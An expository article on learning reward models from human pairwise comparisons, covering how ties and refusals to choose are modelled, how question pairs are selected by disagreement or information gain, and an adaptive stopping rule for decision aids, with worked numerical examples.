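Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good behaviour, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers, and the program controlling a simulated robot learned to earn as much predicted reward as possible. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught the robot to do one backflip after another.

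For most tasks, paid contractors answered with the arrow keys. Left and right chose a clip, up meant "tie" and down meant "can't tell". Each recorded answer gave the two clips weights that add up to 1.

| Answer | Weight on left clip | Weight on right clip |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | 1 | 0 |
| Right is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Can't tell | not recorded | not recorded |

The reward model adds up the reward it predicts over each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then reduces the following penalty:

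penalty = −weight(left) × ln P(left) − weight(right) × ln P(right)

Suppose the model gives the left clip a 95% chance of being chosen. If the contractor chose that clip, the penalty is 0.05. If she answered "tie", the penalty is 1.52, and training can lower it to 0.69 by making the two clips' totals equal. Training therefore treats a tie as evidence that the clips are equally good.

The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, so the model never predicts more than a 95% chance that a contractor will choose either clip. This limits the penalty for a wrong answer to about 3, so a single mistake can't distort the rewards much.

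The paper describes the fourth answer as meaning that the contractor was unable to compare the clips. But the instructions told contractors to click "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In one task, the researchers expected many such answers because a pendulum would swing off the screen. It makes sense to record nothing in these cases, because the contractor lacked information.

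Two clips can also be hard to compare when each is better in a different way, but the instructions usually specified which quality took priority. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height only broke ties. The contractors were therefore judging how well each clip met the researchers' standard, not reporting their own preferences. The paper doesn't report how often they clicked "tie" or "can't tell".

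The paper also describes no repeated questions, so it doesn't measure how often people reversed their answers. The robots' behaviour kept changing during training, so the same two clips were unlikely to come up twice. On Atari games, training with human answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers list inconsistency between the contractors who gave the answers as a possible reason.

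### Choosing pairs on which several models disagree

To select pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the three predictions varied most. If the models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the person prefers the left clip, an answer will help to show which of them is wrong. If all three predict 50%, the learner skips the pair. This should stop it from repeatedly asking about a pair on which the person has no preference.

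Selection by disagreement still favours closely matched pairs, because the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where the two clips score equally. If the three models estimate one clip's lead over the other at −1, 0 and 1, they give it a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of being preferred. For a second pair, estimates of 4, 5 and 6 are just as far apart, but all three chances are above 98%. The learner will therefore choose the first pair, which a person is more likely to find difficult.

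The researchers tested selection by disagreement by replacing it with random selection. They averaged five runs with 700 simulated answers on each robotics task, and three runs with 5,500 on each Atari game. They report that selection by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and they call it a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. The simulated respondent always chose the clip with the higher true reward, or reported a tie if the rewards were equal. Clips could not confuse it, so the test doesn't measure any harm from giving people harder pairs.

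*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated respondent that declines to choose between two clips when their true rewards are too close. On four tasks, the respondent could answer only 13% to 32% of the pairs selected by a method based on disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% for a basic method. Yet the method based on disagreement trained better robots than the basic one on all nine tasks in the study. This may be because the answers it received were more useful, or because it combined several reward models.

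The timing of the comparisons had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Information gain

Suppose a household robot is learning how fast its owner would like it to reach for a plate. Her ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but she would hardly notice the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a question can seem ideal for the robot's learning and be nearly impossible for a person to answer.

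A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second divides the possible ideal speeds at 5, as does a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose the person comparing the clips has an ideal speed of 3, and her utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the better of 4.9 and 5.1 only 55% of the time, but the better of 2.5 and 7.5 98% of the time.

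An older method, volume removal, selects the question that it expects to rule out the most possible preferences. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question by this measure. The method treats an unpredictable answer as informative, even if the answer is unpredictable only because the person is guessing. They propose selecting the question with the highest information gain instead:

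information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given her preferences)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for a fair coin toss. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The robot subtracts from this the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her preferences, averaged over the preferences she might have. The next table assumes two equally likely sets of preferences, A and B.

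| Question | Chance of "left" under A | Chance of "left" under B | H(answer) | Remaining uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A clip that both A and B favour | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| A clip that only A favours | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Volume removal gives the same score to the top and bottom rows. Information gain rules out the top row because she would be guessing, and the middle row because the robot can already predict her answer.

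But the formula can only avoid questions that its model of the person predicts will be hard, which under Bradley–Terry are pairs with similar utilities. If one clip is much faster and the other much safer, the model may predict a confident answer from someone who finds them incomparable. The model also doesn't account for clips that are hard to follow. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits their method.

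### Testing the questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a task with a physical robot. Each person answered forced-choice questions, 15 selected by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each question, participants rated how easy it was and said whether they could tell the clips apart.

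Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the clips apart, though this difference was significant only in the two simulated tasks. At the end of those two tasks, each participant compared the behaviours the program had learned from each set of questions, and on average they preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions.

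These results are good evidence against volume removal, but the study didn't include random selection. In the researchers' simulations, information gain was only slightly better than random selection at avoiding wrong and "about equal" answers. The researchers also had participants rank the relevant features before they began, to make them more consistent. People who haven't thought about their priorities may find the same questions harder.

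### Two ways to model a tie

Only the simulated users could answer "about equal". The program treated this answer as a sign that the user couldn't perceive the difference in reward. In one test the program ignored these answers, and the researchers had to remove each of those pairs from the list to stop the program from asking about it again. Using the "about equal" answers improved learning on three of the four tasks and made little difference on the fourth.

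The formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for "about equal" has the same form as a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out both. Each outcome has a strength s, equal to e raised to the power of its utility. In Davidson's model,

P(a over c) = s(a) / [s(a) + s(c) + 2ν√(s(a) × s(c))]

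P(tie) = 2ν√(s(a) × s(c)) / [s(a) + s(c) + 2ν√(s(a) × s(c))]

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and if ν is 1, two equally good outcomes tie half the time.

Two of the tenant's flats, a and c, have utilities of 2 and 1. Their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the square root of the product is 4.48. With ν at 1, the denominator of each fraction is 7.39 + 2.72 + 2 × 4.48 = 19.07. The tenant chooses a 38.7% of the time, calls a tie 47.0% of the time and chooses c 14.3% of the time.

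Rao and Kupper start from a threshold of perception, and their formula is

P(a over c) = s(a) / [s(a) + θ × s(c)]

The chance that c is preferred to a has the same form, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ is 3, equally good outcomes again tie half the time.

How much a learner loses by mishandling ties depends on the choice of model. The table shows the lead a learner would estimate for a if it used the basic Bradley–Terry model and either dropped ties or counted each tie as half a vote for each flat. The true lead is 1.

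| Model of the tenant | Chooses a | Tie | Chooses c | Lead if ties are dropped | Lead if ties are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |

If people's answers follow Davidson's model, dropping ties wastes answers but doesn't bias the result, because the ratio of the probabilities of the two decisive answers is the same as under Bradley–Terry. If they follow the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the preferred clip's lead. Splitting ties evenly between the two clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, shrinks the lead under both models. This probably did little harm, because they rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread.

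Neither model can represent incomparability, because the chance of a tie depends only on the difference in utility, as in the small-difference model of coin flips.

### What happened when researchers modelled ties

Most collections of comparisons for training language models contain only decisive answers. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and that someone who would have reported a tie chooses at random when forced. This in effect splits the ties between the two responses, so the learner underestimates how strongly people prefer one to the other. The error follows a known formula, so the researchers can correct for it during training.

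They tested the correction on human comparisons of chatbot responses. A small language model's accuracy at predicting which response people had preferred rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. They also tested a larger model, using two other language models as judges. The judges chose the responses from corrected training in 56% and 54% of their decisive judgements.

These gains probably did not come from a better account of ties. The setting that worked best implies that people call two equally good responses a tie two-thirds of the time. But when Liu and colleagues had two language models label ties in the same collection of more than 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553, or about 2% at most. The correction also resembles existing methods that require a minimum gap between the preferred response and the other one, and requiring that gap may be enough to help. The assumption of random choice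 is also questionable, since the people who flipped coins in the kidney study seemed to lean the same way as everyone else.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on the labelled ties. The version that modelled ties beat the standard version more often as the share of ties in the training data rose, and did best when every pair was a tie. That last comparison was easy to win, because the standard version was trained to pick winners and losers in pairs that another model had labelled as ties. The researchers had no human-labelled ties, which they name as their main limitation.

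To construct ties, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence in a translation task and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Standard training gave worse results when the tied pairs were added, because it treated the slightly higher-scoring translation as a real winner. Versions based on Davidson and on Rao–Kupper avoided this loss and changed the original model less. On new translations, the Rao–Kupper version recognised 72% of ties, compared with 33% for a standard model trained only on clear pairs. However, it recognised fewer of the clear pairs, 75% instead of 87%.

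*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also finds that ignoring ties makes learning less efficient. Theory and tests with artificial labels therefore support modelling ties fairly strongly, but the benefit is much less certain for ties that people report.

### Ties and refusals in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still discard ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses to legal questions using a fixed set of rules and keeps only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons because the rest are ties.

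*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also discards weak preferences. Participants could answer that one response was much better, that it was slightly better, or that the two were about the same. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, and they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This gives cleaner labels, but a model that passes the test may still do badly on comparisons where the preference is slight.

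*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) warns of a similar problem with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. Ties are most common when two models are nearly even, so dropping ties makes it look easier to tell which model is better than it is.

A draw between two responses may reveal little about the models that wrote them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 votes from such comparisons, of which 30% to 40% were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. When the researchers skipped this update, predictions of later votes improved by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

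Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, their responses are equally good, but one model may be far better at chemistry. Treating a draw as equality is therefore more justified when a learner scores individual responses or clips than when it scores whole systems.

Refusals other than ties get less attention. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), the people who checked the results could choose either response, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge". The last option doesn't distinguish people who judged both responses bad from people who couldn't judge, so a learner that discards it loses the information that both responses were bad, while one that treats it as "both bad" will sometimes be wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that even some decisive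 answers don't reflect a preference, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to identify these answers.

### Does it still pay to choose the pairs?

Avoiding pairs that look alike helps when people judge robots. In *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours indistinguishable. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and always right once the behaviours were different enough.

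Mu and colleagues use refusals to find pairs that people can compare. Their program places every clip on a map. It moves two clips apart if the person chose between them and closer together if she refused, and then favours pairs that are far apart. In a small test with human labelers, people could answer 63% of its questions, compared with 53% when the program selected by disagreement alone. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time, up from 67%.

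When Mu and colleagues asked only about the pairs that seemed easiest to tell apart, success on one task fell from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too alike. The map also relies on the assumption that people refuse to choose because two clips are similar. If someone refuses because one clip is faster and the other is safer, the program will place two very different clips close together on the map.

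The evidence for language models is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection of pairs with an adaptive method on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The adaptive method improved response quality little or not at all, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on randomly selected pairs.

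They tested only one adaptive method, which selects prompts where the model's responses are uncertain and then pairs with a large predicted difference in reward. Other methods may do better. Zhao and Jun (2026) report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that two new methods designed for comparisons need fewer labels than existing adaptive methods.

Oh and colleagues also used AI models to label the pairs, so their study can't show whether adaptive selection makes questions easier for people. Asking people fewer questions may not save enough money to justify much extra computing. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

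## A simulated learner that uses reports of indecision

Reward learners usually discard a refusal to choose or record it as a tie. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si treat it as evidence about what the person values. In their simulations, this lets a learner reach accurate estimates with far fewer questions. They also prove that some values cannot be detected from answers about single cases, however many questions the learner asks.

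Part of their motivation came from interviews in which 20 people each made three choices between kidney patients. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts by hand and with a language model, and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. But they counted hedges such as "I guess", which are common in ordinary speech, so this is only weak evidence that people felt torn.

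### Evidence for each side

In the model, a person has several priorities, whose weights add up to 1. When she compares two outcomes, each priority favours one of them by some amount or is neutral. She multiplies that amount by the priority's weight, then adds up the evidence for each outcome separately. For example, she might compare two kidney patients on features that each range from 0 to 1.

| Priority | Weight | Lead | Evidence for A | Evidence for B |
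|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependants | 0.5 | A by 0.6 | 0.30 | – |
| Years of life gained | 0.3 | B by 0.7 | – | 0.21 |
| Time on the waiting list | 0.2 | B by 0.1 | – | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | – | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The total evidence is r = 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53, and the balance is k = 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07. Two thresholds determine her state of mind:

- If r is below the indifference threshold, she is indifferent.
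- If r is high enough but the size of k is less than the conflict threshold times r, she is in conflict.
- Otherwise, she prefers the side with more evidence.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.4. The total of 0.53 is high enough to rule out indifference, but the balance of 0.07 is below 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.21, so she is in conflict. With a conflict threshold of 0.4, she decides only if one side has at least 70% of the evidence, and A has 57%.

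This conflict would persist in a small-improvement test, where B is made slightly better, because with 0.30 in favour of A she stays in conflict for any evidence for B between 0.13 and 0.70. The models of ties used in reward learning can't represent the difference between this conflict and indifference. If A instead led by 0.14 on dependants and tied on everything else, the balance would again be 0.07, but she would be indifferent.

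Flanigan and Si's "indifference" is closer to not caring about small differences. It doesn't mean that she judges the outcomes equally good, since in the last example A is better in one respect and worse in none. It also isn't transitive. If three patients score 1, 0.5 and 0 on dependants and are otherwise the same, she is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third (evidence of 0.25 for each pair), but prefers the first to the third (evidence of 0.50).

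Her answers also contain some noise. When the total evidence is high enough, the chance that she names A is

P(names A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (k − 0.4r)))

The formula for the chance that she names B is the same, with −k in place of k. She reports conflict the rest of the time. In the example, she names A 19% of the time, names B 6% of the time, and reports conflict 75% of the time. For a fixed r, this is the Rao–Kupper model with θ equal to e^(4r). If both thresholds are zero, she never reports conflict and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which has her naming A 67% of the time in the example.

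### How the simulation worked

Each simulated decision had five candidates, described by five features with random values from 0 to 1, and each feature was one priority. Flanigan and Si drew 40 sets of true weights using a method that favours lopsided sets, in which one or two features matter far more than the rest.

The learner was given the features but not the weights, and it started by assigning every set of weights equal probability. Before each question, it drew 50 random pairs and chose the one with the highest information gain, the measure that Bıyık and colleagues used for robots. It updated the probability distribution over the weights after each answer, and its final estimate was the mean of that distribution.

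The researchers measured the error in the weights by adding up the differences between the true and learned values. The total can be at most 2. They also measured loss, which is how much worse the learner's chosen candidate was than the best one. Average loss is expressed as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst of five random candidates. Worst-case loss is the largest loss the learned weights could cause on any decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

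### What forced choice costs

To test forced choice, Flanigan and Si set both thresholds to 0.25 and had the simulated people choose even when they were undecided. The learner assumed that all answers followed Bradley–Terry and kept asking questions until its estimates stabilized. When people did follow Bradley–Terry, the error in the weights was negligible. The table shows the results when they resolved their indecision in other ways.

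| What she does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favours the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were between 0.28 and 0.48, but the average losses were small because slightly wrong weights usually lead to the same choice as the right ones. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner estimates 0.5 for each. It will choose the wrong candidate only when the decision is close. But if one candidate scores 1 and 0 on the two features and the other scores 0 and 1, the learner rates them equally and may pick the second, which loses 20% of the largest possible gap. Random candidates are rarely that extreme. An average loss of 1% may be acceptable for recommending films, but the worst case matters more in allocating kidneys, where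 one bad decision can lead to a death.

Each way of choosing affected the weights differently. When people followed their top priority, the learner gave that priority an extra 0.13 of the total weight on average, and overweighted it in 38 of the 40 runs. When people favoured candidates like themselves, in 35 of the 40 runs the learner shifted weight towards the features on which they scored highly. A learner given only decisive answers could treat this favouritism as a considered view about who deserves help.

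Coin flips didn't push the weights in either of these directions, but they still caused errors. They shrink every lead, as Liu and colleagues showed, but by different proportions. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ at 3, a lead of 1 shrinks by 23% and a lead of 3 by 15%, so the learner can't correct the errors by multiplying everything by the same number. Real people may cause smaller errors, since the coin-flippers in the kidney study didn't seem to be evenly split.

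### Dropping refusals or using them

Flanigan and Si then gave several learners 100 questions each. One received forced choices that followed Bradley–Terry exactly, the ideal case for forced choice. For the rest, people could refuse to choose. One of these learners dropped the refusals, though they still counted toward the 100, and the others used them as evidence. The table shows the main results, with both thresholds set to the same value.

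| Measure | Drops refusals | Ideal forced choice | Uses refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in weights after 100 questions, thresholds of 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| Average loss after 25 questions, thresholds of 0.4 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Average loss after 25 questions, thresholds of 0.6 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

With thresholds of 0.4, the learner that used refusals needed about 25 questions to bring the error in the weights below 0.05. Most people would be willing to answer that many, but few would answer hundreds. The thresholds can't affect ideal forced choice, because the simulated people in that condition never refuse, so the difference between 1.2% and 0.8% must be due to chance. The advantage of using refusals is far larger than that difference.

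Dropping refusals was worse than forcing a choice, and at thresholds of 0.6 the error after 100 questions was 0.62. One reason is that a dropped refusal leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged, so the learner tends to pick another pair of the same kind and get another refusal.

The other reason is that the remaining answers are a biased sample. In the example with the two patients, A gets 78% of the decisive answers. From this, a learner that assumes Bradley–Terry would infer a balance of 0.12 when the true figure is 0.07, exaggerating it by 77%. If all the evidence favoured A and totalled 0.5, dropping refusals would exaggerate the balance by only 39%. Because the distortion is greater when priorities conflict, it changes the estimated weights, and asking more questions of the same kind may never correct it.

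Using "about equal" answers also helped in most of Bıyık and colleagues' robot simulations. But a tie can carry less information than the answer it replaces. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), simulated people rank several options and use cards to show the size of the gaps between them. Each tie removes a measured gap, which gives the learner more information than a simple "A is better". As more options tied, one measure of ranking accuracy fell from 0.418 to 0.335 for one learner and from 0.354 to 0.285 for another.

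### Why a refusal can say more than a choice

Suppose a person cares about only two features, with weight w on dependants and 1 − w on years of life gained. Patient A scores 1 higher than patient B on dependants, and B scores 1 higher than A on years of life gained. If she has to choose and picks A, the learner learns only that w is above 0.5. If she reports conflict, her two weights must be fairly similar, so w lies in a band around 0.5. The next table assumes that every value of w is equally likely at the start and that her answers contain no noise.

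| Conflict threshold | Range of w if she names A | Range of w if she reports conflict | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (forced choice) | 0.5 to 1 | – | 1.00 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.52 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.57 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.92 bits |

At a threshold of 0.2, a refusal narrows w down twice as much as a decisive answer. At 0.8, a refusal rules out very little, and the question is less informative than a forced choice. The option to refuse also makes decisive answers more informative, because she names A only when she clearly favours it.

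The contrast is sharper if the learner allows for mistakes. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), a decisive answer means only that the chosen outcome isn't worse than the other by more than a margin of error, while indifference means that the two differ by no more than that margin. With a margin of 0.2 in the same example, choosing A implies only that w is above 0.4, while a report of indifference implies that w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

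This is why Flanigan and Si's learner didn't avoid pairs that people were undecided about. At most thresholds it asked about a mix of pairs, some likely to get a decisive answer and others a refusal. Bıyık and colleagues used the same measure to steer robots away from hard questions, because they expected people to answer those at random. If people reliably say they can't decide, a hard question has a predictable answer, and the learner can use it to test its estimates.

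### A boundary without noise

The simulation also gives refusals an advantage that real ones may not have. Noise affects decisive answers and reports of conflict but not reports of indifference. A simulated person reports indifference exactly when their total evidence is below the threshold.

Suppose A now leads by 0.8 on dependants and the patients are otherwise the same, with both thresholds at 0.4. The total evidence is 0.8w, which crosses the threshold when w is 0.5. A person with w at 0.48 always reports indifference and a person with w at 0.52 never does, so one answer tells them apart. Under forced choice, the best question has A leading by 1 on dependants and B by 1 on years of life. The person with w at 0.52 then picks A 60% of the time and the other person picks A 40%, so the learner would need about 67 answers to distinguish them with 95% confidence.

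A learner that finds such boundaries can keep halving the range of possible weights, as in the binary search for a parent attribute. This probably explains much of the tenfold gap between 0.16 and 0.014. Rerunning the simulation with noise at the indifference boundary would show how much of the gap this explains.

The same feature would explain why the learner did nearly as well when people had a single "can't decide" answer for both conflict and indifference. In the example with a lead of 0.8, the person with w at 0.48 would always give that answer, and the person with w at 0.52 would give it only 7% of the time, so the boundary is nearly as sharp. This result is useful to a designer because one button is easier to explain than two. Flanigan and Si see other reasons to keep the answers separate, since indifference shows where a person could easily accept a compromise and conflict shows where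 a compromise would be painful.

In most of the tests, the learner was given both thresholds and the formula for the noise. Flanigan and Si also tested versions without some of this information. One that had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights learned almost as fast. Another was given the thresholds but not the shape of the noise, and did about as well as before, while the same change made forced choice and dropping refusals worse. These results are reassuring, but every version was told which features mattered and correctly assumed that people refuse according to totals and balances of evidence. If someone refused because she thought both patients deserved an equal chance, or because she didn't understand the question, her refusals would distort the estimates in every version.

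### How often would people refuse?

The simulated people in the published results are undecided very often. With an indifference threshold of 0.4, someone who cares about only one feature would be indifferent on 64% of random pairs. Someone who cares equally about two features would be indifferent on 67% and in conflict on some of the rest. With a threshold of 0.2, the person who cares about one feature would be indifferent on 36% of random pairs, which is closer to the 30% of kidney questions on which people flipped a coin. Flanigan and Si report that using refusals sped up learning in every comparison except the one with the most indecision, but the advantage in average loss was smaller at lower thresholds.

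Ideal forced choice did best when indecision was most severe. With thresholds of 0.8, the highest Flanigan and Si tried, the person with one priority would be indifferent on 96% of random pairs, so the learner would receive almost nothing but refusals. They consider forced choice least realistic in this case, because someone who is undecided about nearly everything would still have to choose exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts. They are probably right, and the learner should try different questions before removing the option to refuse.

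They acknowledge that real people may refuse to choose just to save effort. A learner that trusted those refusals would place the weights in the wrong band, so using them could do more harm than discarding them. They also warn that the gains may depend on selecting questions adaptively, since random questions would produce informative refusals less often.

### Priorities that concern a whole rule

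Flanigan and Si's other argument concerns priorities that, unlike those discussed so far, can't be applied to one decision without considering others. Suppose a charity has one food parcel to give away on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each can go to either of two households. A volunteer's brother lives in one of the households. The volunteer puts a weight of 0.9 on making sure that nobody goes without, and 0.1 on helping her family.

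| Plan | Nobody goes without | Helps her family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parcels to her brother | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both parcels to the other household | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner asks her who should get Monday's parcel. Her egalitarian priority favours her brother if the other household gets Tuesday's parcel, and the other household if her brother gets it. The question doesn't mention Tuesday. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, the egalitarian evidence cancels out and she leans towards her brother because of the family priority alone. The same happens when the learner asks about Tuesday. The learner concludes that she cares only about family and gives both parcels to her brother. That plan is worth 0.10 to her, while another available plan is worth 0.95.

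The learner's plan gets worse as she becomes more egalitarian, and at the extreme it is as bad as the worst plan available. Asking more questions doesn't help, because her egalitarianism weakens her preference for her brother, and a learner that doesn't know how noisy her answers are can't tell whether the preference is weak or the answers are noisy. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way on every question, no method can recover its weight from comparisons of single decisions.

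Other priorities produce answers that the learner misinterprets. Suppose a woman wants a to receive 55% of the parcels and b 45%. Giving a parcel to a improves the split by 0.6 on her measure if b gets the other parcel, and worsens it by 0.4 if a gets both. On average this favours a, so she names a every time, and the learner gives a everything. Her answers perfectly fit a simple preference for a, so the learner can't detect its mistake from them.

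Whether letting the volunteer refuse helps depends on how she evaluates the possible plans. If she averages over them, her egalitarian priority adds nothing to either side. The total evidence is only 0.05, so with thresholds of 0.4 she would report indifference, although she cares a great deal about who gets the parcels. If she instead considers the strongest case for each household, the evidence is 0.95 for her brother and 0.90 for the other household. She would then report conflict, which would at least give the learner a reason to ask what is troubling her.

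Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning each description into a formula, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. If someone mentions a new priority later, the learner can reinterpret her earlier answers. They haven't tested this on people, and an error in turning "nobody should go without" into a formula could be as harmful as a wrong weight. The method also can't recover the weight of a priority that cancels out in every comparison. To do that, the learner has to compare whole plans. If the volunteer had to choose between one parcel each and both for her brother, her answer would probably reveal what her answers to two questions about single parcels had not.

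## Choosing the next pair and deciding when to stop

Flanigan and Si's learner was designed to estimate a person's priorities accurately. Someone who only has to pick one option from a list doesn't need such an accurate estimate, because it doesn't matter to her whether the ninth-best option beats the tenth. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes a decision aid for this case called ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons). It presents each pair at most once, re-ranks the options after every answer, and stops when its top-ranked option is unlikely to be much worse than the true best.

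### From ratios to scores

ALEC requires the person to say which option is better and, as in the analytic hierarchy process, how many times better it is, usually on a scale that stops at 9.

Suppose she is comparing three holiday cottages and contradicts herself as in Greco and colleagues' example: a is twice as good as b and b is three times as good as c, but a is only four times as good as c. The program takes logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and finds the scores x that minimise

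sum over answered pairs of [ln(ratio of i to j) − (x(i) − x(j))]²

This least-squares method spreads the contradiction evenly over the three answers and gives the cottages priorities of 4.6 : 2.6 : 1. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) notes that the result is always the geometric mean of the priorities from all spanning trees. Greco and colleagues prefer to keep each tree's priorities separate.

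The method has a unique solution only if the answered pairs connect all the options, directly or through others. With 15 options, this requires answers to at least 14 of the 105 possible pairs.

### Effective resistance

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek assume that every answer contains an independent random error of the same typical size, σ, on the logarithmic scale. If σ is 0.3, a typical answer is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.35. For a fixed set of questions, the variance of the estimated gap between two options is σ² × R, where R is the effective resistance between them. This is the resistance between the two options in an electrical circuit where each answered pair is a wire with a resistance of 1.

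If she has answered a–b and b–c, the current from a to c has to pass through both wires, so the resistance is 2. Asking a–c directly adds a wire with a resistance of 1 alongside that path, and the resistance falls to

1 / (1/2 + 1/1) = 2/3

The typical error in the a–c gap falls from 1.41σ to 0.82σ. Repeating the a–b question, if ALEC allowed it, would lower the resistance only to 1.5. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) had already identified the square root of the resistance as what determines how fast errors shrink.

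Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that, of all the single unasked questions, the direct comparison reduces the resistance of a given gap the most. The learner still has to decide which gap to measure. Suppose σ is 0.3 and a is in the lead, estimated to be 1.35 times as good as b and 1.49 times as good as c. The resistance is 1 between a and b, and 4 between a and c, so there is a 16% chance that b is really better than a, and a 25% chance that c is. If the answer leaves the estimates unchanged, asking a–b lowers the chance for b to 8%, while asking a–c lowers the chance for c to 7%, so the a–c question is more useful even though b is closer to a.

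ALEC would ask a–b, because it always starts with the highest-ranked rival. The researchers call this a deliberately simple heuristic, and they tested a variant that picks the question expected to reduce the chance of error most. After the same number of questions, the variant found the best of 15 options 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points more often, and the best of seven slightly less often. The simple rule therefore loses little accuracy, and a user can see why the program is asking each question.

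### The procedure

1. The program asks n questions about n options. The first n − 1 connect all the options, and one more closes a loop.
2. It computes the scores and ranks the options.
3. It checks the stopping rule. It also stops if it has asked 2n further questions or has no pairs left.
4. Otherwise it lists the pairs in the order first–second, first–third and so on to first–last, then second–third, second–fourth and so on. It asks the first pair on the list that it hasn't asked yet.
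5. It returns to step 2 and makes a new list.

The paper illustrates this with published judgements about how much people drink of seven beverages. Six answers connect the beverages and put water first, ahead of coffee and soda. Those answers already compare water with coffee and soda, so the program asks about water and tea, then water and beer. After these answers, the calculated chance that water isn't really first is at most 5%, and the program stops with 8 of the 21 possible judgements.

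That example assumes quite accurate answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend a more cautious setting for practice. With that setting, the limit after the same eight answers would be about 23%, even if the program allowed for a small loss, and the program would keep asking questions.

### Stopping at a tolerable loss

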